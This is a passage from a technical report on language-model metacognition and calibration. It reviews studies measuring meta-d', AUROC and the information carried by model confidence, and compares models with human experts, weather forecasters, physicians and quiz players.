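$$\text{efficiency}=\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings reflected all the available information. Someone with a d' of 3 and an AUROC of 0.80 has a meta-d' of about 2 and an efficiency of 0.67. Someone with a d' of 1 and an AUROC of 0.66 has an efficiency of 1, despite the lower AUROC.

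### Three models on two-choice tasks

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In three tasks, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, came from speech or writing, or was missing a "the". They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The first task used 20,000 sentences, and the other two used 10,000 each.

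| Task | Model | d' | meta-d' | Efficiency | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.874 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.805 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.852 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.726 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.629 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.668 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.772 |
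| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.565 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.546 |

Every model fell short of the ideal on every task, though Mistral came close on the first. GPT-5's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 across tasks, but its efficiency hardly changed. The differences in its AUROC therefore came mostly from GPT-5 being better at some tasks than others, and AUROC alone would exaggerate how much its self-knowledge varied.

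The same pattern holds across all nine results. The rank correlation with d' was 0.9 for AUROC but only about 0.45 for efficiency, where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order. AUROC and efficiency can also rank two results in opposite orders. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC but a lower efficiency in judging positive and negative sentences than Mistral had in telling speech from writing.

DeepSeek was the best of the three models at telling speech from writing but had the lowest efficiency on that task, so being good at a task doesn't guarantee efficient use of the evidence. The models' efficiency ranking also depended on the task. Mistral and GPT-5 were roughly level on the first task, and GPT-5 led on the second. On the third, the differences were too uncertain to matter much. Three models are too few to show whether efficiency generally correlates with ability, and psychologists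 have found that the efficiency ratio isn't completely independent of d'.

Servajean and Servajean also tested whether the models would change their answers when the prompt described one of the two possible answers as high-risk. GPT-5 moved its cutoff, c, away from the risky answer every time. When the task was to tell speech from writing, its c was −0.13 without a warning, −1.21 with a warning about one answer and 1.00 with a warning about the other. The other two models usually moved their cutoffs in the right direction but by less, and for each of them one of the six warnings made no significant difference.

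If a model became more cautious by switching answers at random, its d' would fall. In 23 of 27 comparisons, d' showed no clear change, which suggests that the models mostly gave up answers for which they had weak evidence. GPT-5, which shifted the most, accounts for three of the four exceptions. Still, the results fit Kalai and colleagues' finding that models make some use of their uncertainty when a prompt states the stakes.

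### Questions without two choices

The ratio doesn't work for open questions. A model asked for the capital of Australia can name any city, so there are no hits and false alarms from which to calculate d'. Treating "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of sentence and the model's confidence as the evidence doesn't solve the problem, because d' and meta-d' then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and their ratio will be close to 1 regardless of the model's self-knowledge. Cacioli used the ratio this way in an early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* and later withdrew it for this reason.

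Another experiment showed that the ratio can be unstable. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), Cacioli ran the same small Llama model on the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16-bit precision and in a compressed version. The ratio for arts and literature was the lowest of four subjects in the compressed version (0.61) and the highest at 16 bits (1.54). The order of the subjects by AUROC was the same both times. All the d' values were below 0.9, and dividing by such small numbers magnifies small errors in the ratio.

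For open questions, Cacioli uses a measure from information theory instead:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, measured in bits, and I is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the confidence is known. If a share p of the answers is right, then

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The hypothetical Model B from the start of this report got 60 of its 100 answers right, so H is 0.971 bits. B is calibrated, so each of its 60 answers with 90% confidence leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, and each of the 40 with 15% confidence leaves 0.610 bits. The average is

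$$0.6\times0.469+0.4\times0.610=0.525.$$

B's confidence therefore removes 0.446 bits, or 46% of the uncertainty. Model A's confidence removes none, because it stated 80% every time. Model C also scores 46%, because it groups its answers as B does and differs only in stating the wrong confidence for each group. A model that stated 15% where B states 90%, and 90% where B states 15%, would score 46% too, so the measure should be read together with AUROC.

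It also controls for accuracy less well than the ratio does. Dividing by H adjusts for the number of right answers but not for how much evidence the answerer had, so a higher score can still reflect better answers rather than better self-knowledge. Ideal judges with a d' of 1, 2 and 3 would score about 6%, 19% and 32%, even though each uses all the evidence it has.

### Four models and a faulty scorer

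Cacioli applied the information measure to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. Confidence was the average log probability of the words in each answer. The table gives results at a temperature of 1, before and after a correction to the scoring.

| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Uncertainty removed, TriviaQA | Uncertainty removed, Natural Questions |
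| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B base | 42.8% → 47.8% | 29.2% → 30.0% | 14.0% → 14.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% → 56.0% | 32.8% → 20.6% | 24.3% → 8.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% → 58.4% | 27.6% → 26.3% | 19.2% → 15.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% → 62.7% | 14.3% → 15.1% | 10.8% → 10.8% |

With the original scoring, the models' ranking by information on TriviaQA was the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy. If that held generally, it would be worrying, because it would mean that models become worse at recognizing their mistakes as they learn more.

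The cause was largely the program that marked the answers. It compared each answer with a list of accepted ones and often missed a correct name inside a longer sentence. When people checked 1,200 answers, they found that the program had marked 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's as wrong. Mistral tended to write long answers, and the program had underestimated its accuracy by 13 points. The marking errors probably also made Mistral's confidence look more informative than it was, because long and short answers can differ in average word probability whether or not they are right.

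Cacioli changed the program to mark an answer correct if it contains an accepted answer. Mistral then fell from first to third in information on TriviaQA. The rank correlation between information and accuracy went from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA, and was 0.00 on Natural Questions. In a further check, 18% of the answers that the new program rejected were right, and this rate differed between models.

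Even a correct −0.80 would be weak evidence with only four models. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, and 8 of those give a rank correlation of at least 0.80 in either direction, so chance alone would produce a result this strong one time in three. A perfect correlation in either direction would occur by chance one time in twelve. The models also aren't fully independent, because two of them are the same Llama model before and after post-training.

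The difference between the models is better supported than its relation to accuracy. On TriviaQA, the most informative model's confidence removed almost twice as much uncertainty as the least informative model's. This difference matters when a system can decline to answer. After Cacioli dropped the half of the answers with the lowest confidence, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 58% to 83%, overtaking Gemma's, which rose from 63% to 80%.

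Raising the temperature made all four models less accurate, but for three of them, confidence was about equally informative at temperatures between 0.3 and 1. This is also some evidence that accuracy and self-knowledge can vary partly independently within a single model.

### Comparisons with more models

A larger study suggests the opposite of Cacioli's original claim. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), Cacioli asked 33 models 1,500 MMLU questions and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. More accurate models tended to have a higher AUROC, with a rank correlation of about 0.77 calculated from the published figures. Gemma 3 1B got 39% right and had an AUROC of 0.498, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 95% right and had an AUROC of 0.806.

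This fits the eye-chart example, but accuracy doesn't explain everything. GPT-5.4 and gpt-oss-20B, both from OpenAI, had similar accuracies of 90% and 88%, but their AUROCs were 0.649 and 0.793. Among the 13 models with an accuracy above 93%, the rank correlation falls to about 0.27. Part of that fall is unavoidable, because these models' accuracies are so close together and each AUROC depends on few mistakes (only 74 for Opus 4.6).

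Self-knowledge doesn't follow accuracy across subjects either. The models' confidence was best at separating right answers from wrong ones on applied subjects such as law and medicine, where they were least accurate. Kadavath and colleagues had found something similar for calibration across BIG-bench tasks.

The atlas also directly separates accuracy from self-knowledge by following the same questions from an older model to a newer one. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771. The older model had answered 321 questions wrongly with a confidence of at least 70, and the newer one got 83% of them right. On the rest, the newer model's confidence was less than 3 points lower than the older model's. Its AUROC was higher mainly because it no longer made most of the old mistakes.

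Claude Opus improved differently between versions 4.1 and 4.5. Its AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798, although its mistakes fell only from 86 to 79. On the confident mistakes that remained, average confidence fell from 89 to 81. Cacioli calls this a gain in self-monitoring. But confidence fell just as much, from 86 to 78, on the questions the new version now got right. Opus 4.5 seems to have become better at detecting hard questions, which is useful but different from detecting its own wrong answers.

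Cacioli's *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) had 20 models choose whether to keep or withdraw each answer, and claims that accuracy and self-knowledge are "largely inverted". The evidence for this is weak. The rank correlation is only about −0.2 for the 12 models whose ranks the paper prints, and Cacioli later found a scoring error in the analysis. After the correction, a model's AUROC on the battery did not predict its AUROC in the atlas at all.

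Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and concluded that high accuracy doesn't guarantee reliable confidence. Most strikingly, Phi-4-reasoning got 91.5% right, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.578. However, they left out responses in the wrong format, 17% on average, and reasoning models often ran out of space before they gave an answer. If the excluded responses were mostly to hard questions, leaving them out would have raised the model's measured accuracy and removed many of its most doubtful answers. The paper also reports two different accuracies for a large Qwen3 model, its example of a model with reliable confidence: 67% in the text and 88% in the table of results.

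The smaller Qwen3 models give a cleaner comparison because they differ mainly in size. When they answered without written-out reasoning, AUROC rose from 0.526 to 0.712 as accuracy rose from 25% to 59%. It then stayed about level, at 0.689 for a model that got 70% right. So the weakest models had almost no self-knowledge, but beyond a moderate level of accuracy, self-knowledge didn't improve as accuracy increased.

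### Does long reasoning harm self-assessment?

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a study by Sha and colleagues in which long reasoning improved models' performance but made it harder for them to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In some model families, the smallest model was best at telling them apart. Training small models on the reasoning of large ones also weakened the small models' self-assessment. But all of the study's tasks involved manipulating digits, where one slip in a long calculation can make an otherwise sound-looking answer wrong.

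Tao and colleagues found that turning on the reasoning mode of eight Qwen3 models raised the AUROC of stated confidence in seven of them. They say this gain didn't depend on higher accuracy, but accuracy rose in all eight, often by 20 points or more.

Two of the models tested, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning and Qwen3-32B without it, can be compared at equal accuracy because both got about 70% of answers right. The AUROC of their stated confidence was nearly equal, at 0.686 and 0.689, as one would expect if reasoning improved self-assessment only by improving the answers. But when token probability was used as the measure of confidence, the small reasoning model did much better, with an AUROC of 0.786 against 0.688. Reasoning may therefore have added information that the model's stated confidence didn't reflect.

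Reasoning might also change the subjects in which a model can judge its own answers well. In the atlas, where the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, confidence was least informative in formal subjects and natural science. Tao and colleagues asked for a short step-by-step analysis and found that models judged themselves better in mathematics and physics than in law and history. This may be because a model can check a calculation it has written out, but not a legal rule it only partly remembers. The two studies also measured confidence differently, so this remains a guess.

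### What would settle the question

A decisive study would need many more models. Cacioli calculates for the battery that a study of 20 models has a 62% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 and only a 25% chance of detecting one of 0.3. An 80% chance would require about 30 models for a correlation of 0.5 and about 85 for 0.3, and more if many of the models came from the same few families.

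Such a study would also need questions that suit the efficiency ratio. Liu and colleagues describe a method for turning multiple-choice questions into choices between two options. Applying it to expert questions would let researchers calculate d' for every model, although it would test whether models can recognize a correct answer, which is easier than producing one. The questions would have to be hard enough for the best models to make hundreds of mistakes. Researchers could also give stronger models harder sets so that all the models had a similar d'. Differences in ability on the task could then not explain any remaining difference in AUROC.

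People would have to check a sample of every model's marks. Besides the wrong marks for Mistral, there was a similar fault in an early version of the atlas, which gave gpt-oss-120B an AUROC of 0.530. The software couldn't find a confidence for 980 of the 1,500 answers and had filled in 50 for each of them. On the answers where it did find one, the AUROC was 0.800.

Finally, the study would have to measure confidence in several ways and on more than one set of questions. Within the atlas, models' AUROCs on two random halves of the questions had a correlation of 0.87, but their AUROCs on the atlas did not correlate with those on the battery. If models ranked in roughly the same order of efficiency across different tests, and that order differed from their order of accuracy, that would be good evidence of a separate ability. If the order changed with each way of asking, there would be no single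 ability to measure, and a developer would have to test each model's confidence in the form people will use.

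## How do models compare with human experts who judge their own answers?

The tests so far mostly compare models with an ideal that people don't reach either. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model's confidence or a doctor's needs to know how well experts judge their own answers. Psychologists and weather forecasters were collecting evidence on this decades before language models existed.

### Do people who know more judge themselves better?

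Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described the hard-easy effect in a 1977 paper on a series of experiments, *Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?* Most questions had two options, and participants picked one and stated the chance that it was right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had already described the main results in a review of the field, *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976).

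Two of the tasks were nearly impossible. People judged whether each of 12 children's drawings came from Europe or Asia, and predicted whether each of 12 stocks would rise or fall. Plous reports in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that they got 53% of the drawings right with a mean confidence of 68%, and 47% of the stocks right with a mean confidence of 65%. Part of the gap comes from the confidence scale, which starts at 50%, so someone who is guessing can only err upward.

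Studying ten labeled examples made people more accurate and much better calibrated when they judged whether handwriting samples were European or American. They got 71% right, while a group that studied the same examples without labels got 51% right.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff then gave general-knowledge questions to 50 doctoral students in psychology and compared the best and worst students on the easiest and hardest questions. The best students were clearly underconfident on easy questions, and the worst were clearly overconfident on hard ones. Confidence nearly matched accuracy when the best students answered hard questions (69% correct, 71% mean confidence) and when the worst students answered easy ones (85% correct, 82% mean confidence). Neither group was well calibrated overall, and calibration depended on how hard the questions were for the person answering.

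The researchers also tested whether experts judge their own answers better within their field, having thought about what is and isn't known there. They gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about other things. The students got 76% right on both halves, and their calibration was no better in psychology. Graduate students are only junior experts, but this is the cleanest result of its kind in the review because the two halves were equally difficult.

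People were generally more confident when the questions were easier. Across 16 experiments or parts of experiments, mean confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. But accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. That is roughly 0.4 points of confidence for each point of accuracy, about the same as the rate implied by Scale's two tests for o3 and well above the 0.1 implied for o1. This comparison is loose because people could not report confidence below 50%, which narrows the range of their answers.

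In separate experiments, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied answers that people felt sure of. According to Plous, people who said they were 100% sure were right between 70% and 85% of the time. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. They were still overconfident after a twenty-minute lecture on odds. They seem to have meant what they said, since 39 of 42 people were willing to bet money on the answers to which they had given odds of 50 to 1 or better. Together they would have lost more than $140.

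Certainty was a much better sign of a correct answer in an experiment described by Lichtenstein and colleagues, in which 20 students gave a probability for every option in a college exam. The students were certain of one option in 77% of their responses, and were right on 98.7% of those. They had presumably studied the material, and nobody had picked the questions for being surprising.

### Weather forecasters and physicians

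Weather forecasters are the usual example of well-calibrated experts. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, reported on 1,951 predictions that he had graded by how sure he was. Those he called almost certain came true 98.5% of the time, and those he called doubtful 78.7% of the time.

American forecasters used to be less reliable. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave 1,095 probabilities of rain or snow, most of which were too high. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that the forecasters were hedging, because people complain more about getting wet than about carrying an umbrella they didn't need. In forecasts the US Weather Bureau collected nationwide in 1967 and 1968, the average gap between forecast probability and observed frequency was only 3 percentage points for the period just after the forecast and 5 points for the most distant period.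 Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, likewise concluded that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both.

Plous compares the forecasters with physicians who estimated the chance that a patient had pneumonia. The forecasters' probabilities almost perfectly match how often the predicted weather occurred, while the physicians' are mostly far too high. The physicians' data come from *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, a 1981 study of doctors treating patients at an outpatient clinic, reprinted as Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009). Although the physicians overestimated the chance of pneumonia, the study found that they were sensitive to which symptoms were more informative and seemed to use the overall frequency of the disease correctly. They were therefore something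 like the hypothetical Model C, whose confidence carried good information but was numerically wrong.

The physicians may also have overstated the probability of pneumonia because missing a case is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. A doctor who says 60% may partly mean that the patient needs a test, and comparing that number with the true frequency of pneumonia would then be a little unfair.

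Both groups were judging the weather or a patient, though, rather than their own answers. A 2013 experiment by Meyer and colleagues is closer to the tests of language models. They gave 118 physicians four written cases, ranging from easy to difficult, and asked them for a diagnosis and a confidence rating. About half of the physicians got the easy cases right, but only 6% did so on the most difficult ones, according to The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health site. Their average confidence was 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones.

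If a rating of 7.2 means 72%, confidence fell by 8 points while accuracy fell by more than 40. That is a drop of about 0.2 points of confidence for each point of accuracy lost, which puts the physicians between o1 and o3. A rating out of ten isn't strictly a probability, and there were only four cases. But the physicians got the most difficult cases wrong nearly every time, and they were only slightly less confident about them.

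The physicians did show some awareness of difficulty by asking for more reference materials on the harder cases, which is the closest thing in the experiment to declining to answer. But the more confident physicians asked for fewer additional tests, so misplaced confidence could keep a doctor from discovering the mistake.

Clinical psychologists have also misjudged how often they are right. In 1962 Stuart Oskamp asked 28 psychology students, 23 trainees and 21 experienced clinicians to decide from personality-test results whether each of 200 hospital patients was there for psychiatric or medical reasons. All three groups were overconfident overall, the students most, but underconfident on the easy cases.

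In Oskamp's better-known study, from 1965, eight clinical psychologists and 24 students read one man's case history in four parts and answered the same five-option questions after each part. After the first part they got 26% right, with a mean confidence of 33%. Their confidence rose as they read more, but their accuracy hardly changed. The psychologists' ratings didn't differ significantly from the students', although with only eight psychologists a real difference could have gone undetected.

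### The role of feedback

Forecasters and physicians differ most obviously in the feedback they get. A forecaster answers the same question every day and learns the answer the next day, while a physician who sends a patient home may never learn what the illness was. Plous notes that expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, who also get regular feedback, show little or no overconfidence either.

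These occupations differ in many other ways, so experiments are better evidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment in which Adams and Adams had people judge whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. After each of five sessions, fourteen people saw how well their confidence had matched their accuracy, and their average mismatch fell by 48%. Six others saw only a count of their responses, and their average mismatch grew by 36%.

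In a 1962 study, Oskamp tried to narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy in two ways, training some students to be more accurate and others to be better calibrated.

| Training | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For accuracy | 67% → 73% | 78% → 78% |
| For calibration | 68% → 68% | 78% → 74% |

Both groups became better calibrated, but only the second changed its confidence. The first group improved in the same way as some of the models trained with GRPO, whose calibration error fell because they got more answers right.

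In *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback every time. They improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A shorter experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern. A forecaster's years of practice may therefore matter less than whether someone tracks their accuracy, which few professions do.

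The learning carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Even forecasters can give less accurate probabilities when the question changes. In one study in the 1976 review, two forecasters estimated the chance that the next day's high temperature would fall within a certain range, and across 241 judgments their probabilities were consistently too high.

Feedback doesn't fully explain why some people estimate probabilities well, because others do so without it. In one experiment, 150 Israeli students, with no training and no expertise in foreign affairs, estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and Russia. Their 1,921 estimates were remarkably close to the true frequencies, and Lichtenstein and colleagues couldn't explain why.

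Correcting a language model's confidence has the same problem with transfer, as Xiao and colleagues found with temperature scaling. A person who sees their poor results can adjust the next day, but a model goes on as before unless someone retrains it, corrects its confidence scores from outside or puts its past results into the prompt. Liu and colleagues cite Steyvers and Peters, who argue that people and models may differ in how much feedback and training can improve their self-assessment, and in whether the skill is general or tied to one task.

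### How confident are experts when they are wrong?

Unlike forecasters, most experts don't have their judgments scored. In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Yuhan Han and Dunning compared such experts with non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their right answers. But according to a summary by the John Templeton Foundation, the experts' advantage could be explained by their getting more answers right. On the questions they got wrong, they were at least as confident as the non-experts.

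Perfectly calibrated experts would also be more confident than novices in their wrong answers. Suppose an expert gets 90 out of 100 questions right and states 90% confidence each time, while a novice gets 60 right and states 60%. Both are calibrated, but the expert has 90% confidence in every wrong answer and the novice has 60%. Looking only at wrong answers therefore makes whoever knows more look worse. Similarly, Humanity's Last Exam can make a calibrated model look overconfident because it keeps the questions that models missed.

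Han and Dunning also used a better measure, called resolution. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts. With acc for overall accuracy and the other symbols as in the formula for calibration error,

$$\text{Brier}=\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})+\frac{1}{n}\sum_m n_m(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_m n_m(\text{acc}_m-\text{acc})^2.$$

The first part depends only on how many answers are right, and the second measures miscalibration. The third is resolution, which is large when accuracy differs a lot between answers given with high and low confidence. Both hypothetical models have zero miscalibration. Model A also has zero resolution, so its Brier score is 0.16 + 0 − 0 = 0.16. Model B has a resolution of 0.135, so its score is 0.24 + 0 − 0.135 = 0.105, as calculated at the start of this report.

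The experts' resolution was low and similar to the non-experts'. This is more worrying than their confidence in wrong answers, but it also has to be judged against their accuracy. Resolution can't exceed acc(1 − acc), where acc is the proportion of correct answers, so the maximum is 0.24 for someone who gets 60% right and only 0.09 for someone who gets 90% right. If experts and non-experts have the same resolution, the experts may be reaching a larger share of their maximum. So the study doesn't show that experts are no better than other people at spotting their mistakes. It does suggest that much of their apparent self-knowledge is just knowledge of the subject. Accurate models are hard to compare with less accurate ones for the same reason.

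### Quiz players against models

*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) compares models directly with human teams in a trivia tournament. Each question gives at least five sentences of clues to the same answer, with the hardest clues first. A team can press a buzzer at any point to interrupt and answer. On one question, whose answer was Van Gogh's self-portraits, GPT-4o buzzed early with "Rodin statues" and lost 5 points, while a human team waited for more clues and earned 10.

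A player who waits is declining to answer for now, so the format tests whether players act sensibly on their confidence. The tournament had 243 questions, 17 teams of experienced players and three models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral 7B. People played against a model in 55 of the 93 matches. The researchers decided in advance when each model would buzz, choosing the first point at which the token probability of its answer passed a threshold.

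The best quarter of the human teams did far better than any model. Their rate of correct buzzes peaked at more than twice that of the best model. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also buzzed with wrong answers considerably more often than people did, especially early in a question.

This is partly because the best players knew more. But the other three quarters of the players were less accurate than the top models for most of each question, and human teams at their level still typically had a better balance of right and wrong buzzes. One player said the models "obviously knew a lot" but were bad at judging how well they knew it.

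In a further experiment, fifteen players each answered 35 to 40 questions, guessing after every clue and saying whether they would buzz. When their guess was right, they would buzz more than half the time on most questions, while the models' rate stayed below 45%. When the guess was wrong, people were usually less likely than the models to buzz. A badly chosen confidence threshold for buzzing can't explain both results, because lowering it makes a model buzz more often whether it is right or wrong. The models' confidence must have distinguished right guesses from wrong ones less well than the players' did.

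As a question gave more clues, people became more likely to buzz when they were right, while the models became less likely to. The extra clues helped the models but didn't make them more confident. Oskamp's psychologists, by contrast, had grown more confident after receiving extra information that didn't help them.

This is real evidence that good players have something those models lacked, but the questions were biased against the models. While writing each question, the writers could see GPT-3.5's answer after every sentence and how confident it was. They had to keep it from getting the answer until the last sentence or two, and the researchers encouraged clues that led it to confident wrong guesses. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are later models from the same company and probably make many of the same mistakes. Nobody wrote the questions to fool the players, and editors made sure that people could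 answer them. A comparable test for people would use questions that another group of good players had answered confidently but wrongly.

A smaller problem is that the researchers had tuned the buzzing threshold on ordinary quiz questions, where an early hunch is more often right. A human team could notice after a few rounds that the early clues were misleading and start to wait longer, but a model's threshold stayed the same all day.

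GPT-4o's ratio of right to wrong buzzes was slightly better than the human players' in every subject category, while GPT-4's was worse in all of them. Sung and colleagues conclude that people are generally better calibrated than models. Their results support this for the strongest teams, and for people in general compared with GPT-4, but they support it much less for an average team compared with GPT-4o.

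Pressing a buzzer doesn't give a probability, so we also can't tell how well calibrated the players were in the ordinary sense. The models did give probabilities, but these were poor. GPT-4o's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.224. Its Brier score was 0.266, a little worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

The researchers prefer their own score, CalScore, which gives more weight to clues on which few human buzzes had been correct. It rewards models for being confidently right before people are, which suits a quiz. Apart from the human weighting, though, it works like a reward based on the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would score best on average by stating 100%. Because a model could improve its score by becoming overconfident, CalScore doesn't measure calibration as this report uses the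 word.

Models made some types of mistakes that people didn't. On a question about Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, models answered "Fermat's Little Theorem" and a children's novel. A player who doesn't know the answer can usually tell that it is a work of philosophy and rule out a theorem. The models had that information too, since they could have discussed Wittgenstein at length, but they still buzzed.

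Cash and colleagues (2025) also compared people and models directly, asking both to judge their confidence before and after a task. Liu and colleagues list this study among those concluding that models' confidence judgments are still far from working well as self-assessment. Both this conclusion and the one from the quiz are about models that are now old. GPT-4o came last on the Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard in November 2026, and the models that now lead on that test and on AA-Omniscience have never been compared with the quiz players.

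### Which experts, and on which questions?

These results could mean that experts have a trait that models lack. The top quiz teams are the best evidence, because they waited when they should have and the models didn't. Weather forecasters have kept their calibration error to a few points over thousands of judgments.

Experts may instead be a weaker standard than people suppose. The physicians in Meyer's experiment barely lowered their confidence on difficult cases, which they nearly always got wrong. Experienced clinicians were overconfident, and psychology students judged their own answers no more accurately in psychology than in other subjects. Plous also reports that people were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15 points when they predicted their own and others' behavior, in experiments with more than 10,000 judgments. The eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident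 by an average of 9 points. The questions differed too much for this comparison to show that the models do better, but it doesn't support the idea that they are unusually bad at judging their own answers.

The second reading fits most of the evidence better, as long as "expert" means an ordinary professional who rarely learns how accurate their judgments were. Quiz players and forecasters are unusual because they practice one kind of judgment, find out quickly whether they were right, and face consequences for being wrong. Models can also appear very well calibrated on one kind of question. On the chemistry questions described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of 0.027, about the same as the Weather Bureau's forecasters had for rain. Neither the forecasters nor the model has been shown to stay this well calibrated when the subject changes.

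Like people, the models showed the hard-easy effect. The effect can therefore arise without the motives that some psychologists use to explain human overconfidence, such as the wish to think well of oneself. Michael and colleagues note that such explanations might have led one to hope for better from machines.

Many of the human studies didn't test experts. Most of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers were undergraduates, and they answered questions about subjects they had no reason to know. The results show reasonably well how people in general judge their own answers, but they are a poor guide to how cardiologists judge their own diagnoses of heart failure.

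Human experts can also decline questions outside their field. A cardiologist who sees a strange rash, for example, can avoid a mistake by sending the patient to a dermatologist. Tests such as AA-Omniscience ask the same model questions on 42 topics. An expert could get a very low hallucination rate on that test by answering only the questions in one field, but this would leave nearly all of the test unanswered. It also takes far less self-knowledge than deciding which of one's answers within a field are doubtful.

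Giving people and models the same questions doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either because, as Michael and colleagues point out, tasks that are difficult for people can be easy for models, and vice versa. If a model gets 90% of an exam right and physicians get 60%, the hard-easy effect alone could make the physicians look overconfident and the model underconfident. On puzzles that are easy for people but hard for models, the result could reverse. A fairer test would use experts in their own field, ask them and the model for the probability that each answer is right, and choose questions so that both get about the same share right, even if that means giving the model harder ones.
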